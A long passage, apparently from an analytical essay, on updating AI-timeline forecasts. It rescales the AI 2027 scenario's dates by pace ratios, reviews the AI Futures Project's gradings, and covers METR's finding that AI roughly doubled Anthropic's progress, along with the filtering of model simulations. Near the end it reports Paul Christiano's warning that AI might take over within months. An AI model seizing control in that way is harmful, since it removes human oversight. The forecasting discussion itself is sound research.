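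This result would therefore remove most of the disagreement about acceleration, which makes it a good signpost. The superforecasters' answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, because their odds rise from 0.09 to 0.22. By Carlsmith's limit, they gave the result at most a 44% chance, since 8% divided by 18% is 0.44. The experts would hardly change their forecasts. They may already have expected AI to succeed at such projects, or may have thought acceleration depended on other things.

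Both groups agreed that a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take about a day, would not be very informative. Many already expected it by 2027. Without the survey, a headline about such a score might still have changed their forecasts.

The pilot had less success finding evidence that would settle how faster progress would affect society. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as global energy use doubling in one year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that progress had become three or even ten times faster, so news about the speed of AI would not close it. All of these figures are rough because the pilot had only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

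Sometimes a forecast event happens almost as soon as the survey ends. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that AI had already reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3.

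Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was now five times as high. But they may have been picturing an AI of the 2030s that could also guide a beginner through the practical work. An AI that passed the same test in 2025 could not necessarily do that. An early result may therefore mean less than the forecasters assumed when they imagined it arriving on schedule, so it would be better to ask them separately about an early and a late arrival.

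In a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those who could use both AI and the internet, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median forecast for the AI group was 27% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The nine who raised theirs may have been reacting to other news, because the surveys were three months apart.

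The forecasters also said how they would react if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%.

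## Measuring how fast events run against a dated scenario

Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the scenarios but not the dates within them. If events follow a scenario in outline but run faster or slower than it described, a planner can keep the sequence of events and change the dates.

Kokotajlo uses this as one of his forecasting methods, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes his four steps. The forecaster writes a detailed, dated trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecaster estimates the pace ratio and adjusts the remaining dates to match. The check on direction has to come first. If governments had banned large training runs in 2026, it would make little sense to describe the world as moving through AI 2027 at 40% speed.

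### Moving the dates

The formula is

arrival = start + (scenario date − start) / pace ratio.

AI 2027 came out in early April 2025 (2025.25 in decimal years). In a footnote, the AI Futures Project puts the scenario's Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point takes 1.75/0.75 = 2.33 years.

| Pace ratio | Years from start to Automated Coder | Arrival |
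|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.92 | Start of March 2028 |
| 75% | 2.33 | Start of August 2027 |
| 100% | 1.75 | Start of January 2027 |
| 125% | 1.40 | Late August 2026 |

The project rounds the first two answers to early 2028 and mid-2027. In the last row, events run ahead of the scenario, and the milestone arrives about four months before the scenario's date.

Falling behind the scenario's pace moves the milestone date more than getting ahead by the same amount. Running 25 points below the pace delays the milestone by seven months, while running 25 points above it brings it forward by only four. A planner who thinks 50% and 100% are equally likely would therefore get too early a date by entering their average, 75%. Those two paces give October 2028 and January 2027, and the midpoint, November 2027, is over three months later than the date for 75%.

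Dividing by the pace ratio also magnifies any uncertainty about the scenario's own date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Automated Coder in 2028 based on a 65% pace, but the August formula gives December 2027 for the same pace. The scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027, and using that date would move the result to about March 2028.

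### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions with events up to the end of 2025. It put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure varied widely between measures.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
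| Time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the team's April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Well above its early-2025 level | About the level the team had assumed for early 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

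The project averaged the results within each category and then across categories, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project rejected equal weighting because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Its main uncertainty is how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and it can observe capability directly.

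That is a good reason, but the choice of averaging rule changes the forecast considerably. A 58% pace puts Automated Coder in April 2028, and an 84% pace around the start of May 2027. Planners who intend to use this method should choose the rule when they write the scenario, before they know which one gives the answer they expect.

They also need to record exactly what the scenario predicts. The time horizon was slightly ahead of the central path, but its pace was only 66% when measured against the graph the team originally published, which contained an error. Depending on which baseline they use, the same measurements could put Automated Coder in December 2026 or late November 2027.

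The project judged most of the qualitative predictions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, to be on pace. But it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the lead among American companies was at most two months. AI also helped much more with coding than with the rest of AI research.

### A month late, or a third slower?

An outside check in October 2025 had been more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August had come true, or very nearly so, by the end of September, and described the delay as a matter of weeks.

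The difference from the February grading came partly from how the tests were scored. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 80% with a method that tries each problem several times and selects an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% with that method in late September, close to the 85% prediction. Commenters disagreed about whether scores from that method should count. They also argued about a test of computer use, because its makers had replaced the version named in the scenario. One older model scored higher on the new version and another scored lower, so it was hard to tell whether the test had become easier.

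A delay of weeks can imply a much slower pace when the prediction is only a few months old. If "August" meant the start of the month, the scenario allowed four months and events took six, so the pace ratio was 67%. If it meant the end of the month, the ratio was 83%. The formula then gives Automated Coder in November 2027 at the slower pace or May 2027 at the faster one, so a one-month ambiguity in the prediction shifts the forecast by six months. One commenter instead used the most recent growth in SWE-bench scores and suggested that the evidence fitted "AI 2029" or later.

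### The August 2026 grading

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The formula converts that range to an arrival date for Automated Coder between March and October 2027. The project had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began estimating separately how much public models and companies' internal models speed up research.

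Newer predictions are better evidence of the current pace, so dropping old ones was reasonable. But SWE-bench had been one of the worst results in February, so some of the increase from 65% may come from removing it rather than from faster progress.

The largest numerical miss was on public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey the project used showed no increase. The project thinks AI has become much more salient anyway and wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure. That may be true, but forecasters who replace a failed measure with their own impression can excuse almost any miss. A better reason to discount this miss is that public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves.

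The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, set in mid-2026, has the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a high priority. The project thinks this had not happened, because it would probably have heard about it. The scenario was more accurate on the technology gap, putting Chinese models about six months behind, while a comparison of ECI scores gave about seven months. The scenario also has the leading company secure itself against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but the project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have done this.

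The predicted Chinese centralisation has not happened, so it has no arrival date and can't be converted into a speed like the other results. Its absence matters for the direction of the story, because rivalry with China influences the decision at the end of AI 2027. Kokotajlo still judged events to be "roughly on track". The method has no rule for how many misses of this kind should make a forecaster abandon the scenario, so that judgement is as open to bias as any other.

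### Measures that changed places

Some measures gave very different results later in 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the scenario's revenue forecast for September 2026 with the actual figure. The scenario forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion. That was already above the scenario's forecast of $55 billion for the end of 2026, which implies a pace ratio of at least 120%.

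If revenue alone determined the timeline, Automated Coder would have arrived by September 2026. Yet in August none of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters had given it more than about a 10% chance of arriving before 2027. One explanation from readers of the project's blog is that revenue can grow through trial contracts and generous financing while AI's abilities don't improve. Competition could also hold revenue down while abilities improve.

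The time horizon fell behind the scenario. The central path that looked accurate in February reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate. METR's measurements passed three hours in April, and in October Todd thought his forecast of six hours by December was on track. Getting from six hours to 120 would take about 17 months at one doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026. The real gap may be smaller, because long horizons are hard to measure, or larger, because in the AI Futures Project's newer model the scenario's pace corresponds to a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026.

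Todd still considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. A scenario can be close to right on average while being well ahead on one measure and well behind on another, so the average is a weak basis for predicting any particular event.

### Slow, or only late

In February, AI's speed-up of AI research had the lowest pace ratio of any measure, at 17%. If the whole scenario moved at that pace, Automated Coder would not arrive until 2035.

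The AI Futures Project attributes the low score to having overestimated the speed-up from AI in early 2025. When the project wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The project thinks the speed-up grew considerably during the year, but only to about the level it had assumed for the start of the year.

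An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a scenario has AI's speed-up of research rising steadily from 20% to 50% over nine months, but the real speed-up rises from 5% to 25% over the same period. The scenario reached 25% after a month and a half, so the pace ratio is 1.5/9, or 17%. But the real speed-up rose by 20 percentage points, two thirds of the 30 that the scenario predicted.

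In a case like this, it may be better to delay the scenario's dates than to stretch them. If research speed-up is about nine months late but growing as fast as the scenario described, Automated Coder moves from January to October 2027. The project says the low score "arguably" judged the scenario too harshly, but accepts that AI was giving researchers less help than the scenario described.

The data are too poor to show how large the shortfall was. METR's trial found a slowdown, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. One reader noted that individual estimates in an Anthropic report ranged from 30% to 700%. Coding is only part of research, so doubling coding speed would speed up research overall by much less.

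### When the speed has changed

A pace ratio is an average since the scenario's start, and stretching the whole calendar assumes that this average will continue. If progress has recently changed speed, the forecaster can rescale only the part of the story that remains:

arrival = today + (scenario date − point reached) / recent pace ratio.

By mid-August 2026, 16.5 months after the scenario's start, events had moved at an average of 75% of the scenario's pace and so had covered 12.4 months of its story. That put them at about mid-April 2026 on the scenario's calendar, 8.6 months before Automated Coder. When Automated Coder actually arrives depends on the pace from that point on.

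| Pace after mid-August 2026 | Months remaining | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.3 | Late January 2028 |
| 75% | 11.5 | Start of August 2027 |
| 100% | 8.6 | Early May 2027 |
| 150% | 5.8 | Early February 2027 |

At 75% the answer is the same as before, because the recent pace equals the average.

The two gradings suggest that the pace had increased. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events covered 5.9 months of it in the nine months to the end of 2025. If the average pace by mid-August was 75%, they covered another 6.5 months of it in the next 7.5 months, a pace of 87%. Applying 87% to the rest of the scenario gives a date of mid-June 2027, about a month and a half earlier than applying the 75% average to the whole scenario.

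This estimate is fragile because the project changed its list of measures between the gradings, and its August range of 70% to 90% is compatible with a recent pace anywhere from 76% to 120%. Measuring over a shorter period makes a change easier to detect but gives a single model release more influence. Still, averages can lag far behind events. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

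### From the early story to the later one

The first two years of AI 2027 mostly continue existing trends. In 2027, the scenario depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* expected roughly the same progress as the scenario until the start of 2027, and doubted only that AI would then be able to run AI research without people. For that reader, the likelihood ratio of an accurate 2025 was close to 1, because they expected about the same 2025 whether or not the scenario was right about 2027.

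Data centres are particularly weak evidence about the feedback. Companies decide to build them long before they open, so a company can add computing power on schedule whether or not its AI is helping the researchers. Another commenter asked whether small delays could compound if acceleration depends on reaching certain abilities at certain times. If they do, the early pace ratio would be too optimistic for the later dates.

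At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Here too, the AI Futures Project adjusted the stretched dates, because it expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. Its quantitative model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. Including AI's effect on hardware research, which the model leaves out, would make these dates earlier. In the adjusted calendar, this final stage lasts about two years, twice as long as Kokotajlo's median at the time.

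Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a more direct criticism, about the link between benchmarks and real research. It uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI on the work their staff give to AI. After an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high.

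Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the subject may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that the scenario's writers knew real work could differ considerably from the benchmark. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario's curve, which would widen the gap over time. His figures come from OpenAI and Google, while the November estimate that put acceleration ahead of the scenario concerns Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

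In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the method only a little weight, moving his model's date for Automated Coder one month earlier because of it. He was encouraged that it roughly agreed with three other ways of estimating the date. That agreement is limited evidence, because estimates of how much AI speeds up research went into both the grading and one of the other methods.

A single pace ratio can also mislead planners about which parts of a scenario to prepare for first. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and describes a pattern of risks appearing before capabilities. If a government postponed its defences against AI-assisted hacking because automated coding was running late, the hacking could still arrive on the original date.

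## Conditioning a timeline model on a surprise

Anyone who rescales a scenario's calendar has to guess how fast events will move from then on. The AI Futures Model calculates that speed from causes such as computing power, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. In November 2026 METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress far more than the model's builders had expected. The builders then found the simulations that matched METR's result and checked when those reached the next milestones.

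### From inputs to dates

The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A training method that needs half as much computing power for the same result therefore doubles effective compute.

An increase in effective compute makes an AI better at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. These experiments make software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. A simulation repeats this loop and records the date when the AI reaches AC, SAR and each later milestone.

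Nobody knows the right inputs, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. The computer picks one value from each range, runs a simulation, and repeats this many times with new values. The median forecast for AC is the date by which half of the simulations have reached AC.

The forecasters then adjust the result for whatever they think the model omits. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60%.

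### Three revisions before the surprise

The project had published an earlier model with AI 2027 in April 2025. That model put the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond AC, in December 2028. Lifland suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found, so he used 2030 instead.

Critics soon pointed out a serious weakness in many of the simulations, which assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second, so evidence about what AI can do today has little effect on the forecast.

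The AI Futures Model replaced this one in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. For example, if full automation is four years away at the ordinary pace of progress, and AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast on average, it arrives in two years and eight months. If AI makes progress only 1.1 times as fast, it takes about a year longer.

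In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new AIs were still following the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

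The two forecasters also gave a little weight to opinion. Some researchers at AI companies had long predicted that AI research would be automated early, and they were repeating the prediction in private as well as in public.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. Until then, the model had relied on time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. The project added revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it). The forecasters liked uplift best because it is easier to say what uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have.

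*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

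The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and starting from that brings AC forward to September 2027. A METR trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 delays AC to spring 2030.

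| Update | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's August date is earlier than the simple calculation suggests partly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AC approaches. His 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because all three methods had produced nearly the same date. Lifland again set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, though by less than before.

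### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what they saw, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, and surveys about the use of AI. They also held about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

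METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

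The staff's own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, because people had answered quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and had warned that the company was overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

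METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased AIs that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included these newer models. The public models' scores alone could reflect one jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might have come from unusually large amounts of computing power, in which case it could be temporary, or from Anthropic tuning the model to its internal tests. The unreleased models make a single jump a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out tuning.

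The public also cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything confidential from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and did so heavily, although METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

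METR had its own reasons for doubt. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster. But some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about 2, but the team still disagreed, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

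### Less than a 4% chance

In their response, published on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, meaning that AI alone would make Anthropic progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The calculation is roughly that progress 1.9 times as fast as before adds 0.9, and 80% of that, the share due to AI, is about 0.7. The same calculation with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a range from 1.24 to 2.6.

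Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast would take much more than a 1.7-fold rise in researchers' productivity. Part of AI's progress comes from bigger training runs, which more productive researchers don't speed up. If that part were half, software progress would have to become 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 times as fast. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more than that, because their experiments also have to wait for computing power.

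Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had put AI's effect on the productivity of research staff at a factor of 1.7 by August, but he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

Kokotajlo's version of the model had the earliest dates of the three, yet in August it gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November. With Lifland's and Halstead's inputs, the chance was even smaller.

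### Filtering the simulations

Filtering revises the forecast using the simulations from the original input ranges. The forecaster discards those whose AI-driven speed-up for November 2026 does not match the observation, and the dates in the rest give the new forecast. The forecasters could instead have picked new inputs that reproduced the observation, but they would have had to choose among many possible sets, each leading to a different future.

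Here is an invented set of 1,000 simulations.

| AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 | Simulations | Share that reach SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 | 700 | 5% |
| About 1.4 | 260 | 20% |
| About 1.7 | 40 | 80% |

Before the observation, 119 of the 1,000 simulations reach SAR by the end of 2027, a chance of about 12%. After the forecaster discards all but the last row, the chance is 80%. This is the simplest form of Bayes' rule, in which each simulation is a scenario that gives the observation a probability of 100% if it matches and zero if it doesn't.

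When Lifland and colleagues filtered their real simulations for a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027, whereas Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028. The filter also changed the model's estimate of present AI abilities. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

A strict filter treats the observation as exact, but METR's estimate is not. In the invented example, METR might have a 60% chance of reporting a figure like this if the true speed-up was 1.7, a 30% chance if it was 1.4 and a 10% chance if it was only 1.2. The forecaster should then weight the simulations by those chances instead of discarding any. The probability of SAR by the end of 2027 comes out at 22%, far below 80%, because the model had so few simulations near 1.7 that an overestimate by METR is more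 likely than a true 1.7. METR's range also extends upwards, so a full calculation would include simulations with higher speed-ups. The February date is the model's median for the arrival of SAR only on the assumption that the speed-up really is 1.7.

### Why the May figure made the date later

The forecasters then added a second condition, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, even though such a speed-up sounds like further evidence of fast progress.

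This is because the date depends on how fast the speed-up is growing as well as on its current level. The May condition removed many simulations that had grown very quickly, from below 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. For example, a simulation that went from 1.1 to 1.7 multiplied the part above 1 by seven in six months. If it does so again, it will reach a speed-up of 5.9 by May 2027. A simulation that started at 1.2 multiplied that part by only 3.5, and at the same rate would reach a speed-up of about 3.5 by then.

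A forecaster who conditions only on the latest result therefore leaves out useful information about the trend. But the May figure is at least as uncertain as the November one, and small errors have a large effect when the speed-up is so close to 1. If the true speed-up in May was 1.1, the simulations with the fastest growth should have been kept.

### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the model with several simpler methods because it had just done badly and they did not want to rely on it alone.

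| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, November figure only | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per ECI point, with its recent rise continued | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI increases their productivity | Mid-2028 |
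| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |

The forecast from research taste is a simplified version of the main model that assumes progress continues at its recent rate. It still puts SAR in 2027, in either July or September depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the inputs. The filtered model gives an earlier date because its AI usually starts with better research taste and because automation continues to speed up progress.

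The method with the latest date uses staff reports, which may exaggerate how much AI helps people. It also assumes steady exponential growth, which the forecasters think may be too slow. The speed-up per ECI point gives two dates, depending on whether the staff reports are right about how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If AI was not helping at all then, the whole speed-up has happened within 12 months, and continuing that trend gives the earlier date.

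Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep AI progress accelerating without a matching increase in computing power.

These methods extend the trend differently, but nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. If METR or the company's staff have overestimated how much AI is helping, several of the dates will be too early. The agreement between the dates doesn't rule out that error, but it suggests that the choice of formula matters less than it seems. A forecaster who accepts the data but distrusts the AI Futures Model still gets a date in 2027 or 2028.

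The project's forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. This was about three years earlier than Lifland's previous median of around 2030. The forecasters gave a probability between 35% and 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the revision.

### Adjusting the model or replacing it

Filtering can only select from the futures a model can produce. If the model leaves out the cause of the acceleration, the surviving simulations will match November for the wrong reason. For example, they might be runs with unusually good research taste, when the real cause was a one-time gain from a new training method. The filtered forecast would then be overconfident about the date because it would extrapolate from the wrong cause.

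A result with a 4% chance under a model does not by itself show that the model is wrong. Even a perfect model will have one such surprise in every 25 independent tests, on average. The result counts against the model only to the extent that some alternative made it more likely. If a forecaster was 90% sure of the model and gave 10% to an alternative under which a speed-up of 1.7 had a 20% chance, observing that speed-up raises the probability of the alternative to 36%. If the speed-up had only a 4% chance under the alternative too, that probability would stay at 10%.

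At 36%, the forecaster should use both models and weight their forecasts rather than switch completely to the alternative. The alternative doesn't have to give an earlier date. A model in which AI now speeds up research a great deal but soon runs short of data could explain METR's result and still put SAR in the 2030s. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

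If the surviving simulations match the observation only with inputs that nobody would otherwise believe, the model's structure is probably at fault. Here the evidence is mixed. The level of research taste in the filtered model may have sounded extreme a year earlier, but preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, had already put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research judgements that a computer can check. Those results were available in August and had led Lifland and Halstead to expect faster progress in research taste.

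The relation between ability and speed-up points more towards a structural error. In the August model, while AC was still far away, each additional ECI point multiplied the part of coding uplift above 1 by a roughly constant factor. METR's result implies that the factor for AI's effect on research had recently been growing. Widening an input range would not make a nearly constant factor grow, so the model would need a different formula.

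Lifland and colleagues examined both new inputs and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their main candidates concerns coding by AIs close to the AC threshold. In August they had listed other weaknesses, including the model's assumption that progress in training data would keep pace with progress in algorithms, and its use of computing power figures from the previous December. Halstead also mentioned rumours of untapped gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which could have produced a burst of progress in 2026.

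The surprise contradicted the assumption that had lengthened the forecasts in December 2025, which was that there would be little speed-up before full automation. That assumption was reasonable at the time, because the best available trial had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026 the blog Second Thoughts objected that the project's overall grade for AI 2027 mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, although the speed-up of research had fallen far behind the scenario.

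By November the speed-up was the measure furthest ahead of expectations. A quantity that doubles every few months is hard to distinguish from zero while it is small. If AI's contribution goes from 5% to 80% in four doublings, a study done at the start will find almost no effect, and its result will be badly out of date within two years.

Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes has a related problem, because unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Without evidence about their direction, widening the range at both ends is better than moving the median.

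Half of the filtered model's simulations reach SAR by February 2027, so the model can be tested very soon. If SAR has clearly not arrived by mid-2027, the model will have lost much of its support, while the simpler methods that give late 2027 or 2028 will have lost much less. However, SAR would first exist inside a company, and outsiders might not know about it.

### Forecasters who moved less

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and argued that many people were making updates they should have made earlier. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work.

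An independent estimate from July also suggested a large effect. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding AIs alone had more than doubled the productivity of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

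Mowshowitz is right that the news was less sudden than the reaction to it. But the earlier figures came from a company describing its own success, or measured researchers' productivity rather than the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's August model already included engineers working twice as fast, and it still gave METR's result a very low probability. It was reasonable to give more weight to an outside group that had seen the internal data, even if some of the revision to forecasts should have come earlier.

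Greenblatt had said in advance how he would respond to this kind of evidence. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as productive, which he thought very unlikely at the time. He meant that AI would have to help as much as getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour worked, in meetings and planning as well as coding. A survey showing only faster coding would not have met this test. He had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

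Others were more alarmed than Mowshowitz. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that AI might take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one serious possibility. He pointed out that a small difference in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date a great deal, so a plan should also work if SAR does not arrive in 2027.

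Naam doubts the measurements themselves. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the confusion of real work. His evidence that AI handles only short tasks inside OpenAI and Google is a reason for caution when using AECI scores to predict the automation of research. It does not directly contradict METR, which limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks. AI could also speed up research a good deal by doing thousands of short tasks that people choose. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting them in this way, with signs that it would soon do more on its own.

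Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures as detailed as those from OpenAI and Google. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would release an analysis of its own speed of progress within weeks. If that analysis includes the length of the tasks its researchers hand over to AI and how often the AI succeeds, forecasters could compare the three companies directly.

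## When no scenario in the set fits

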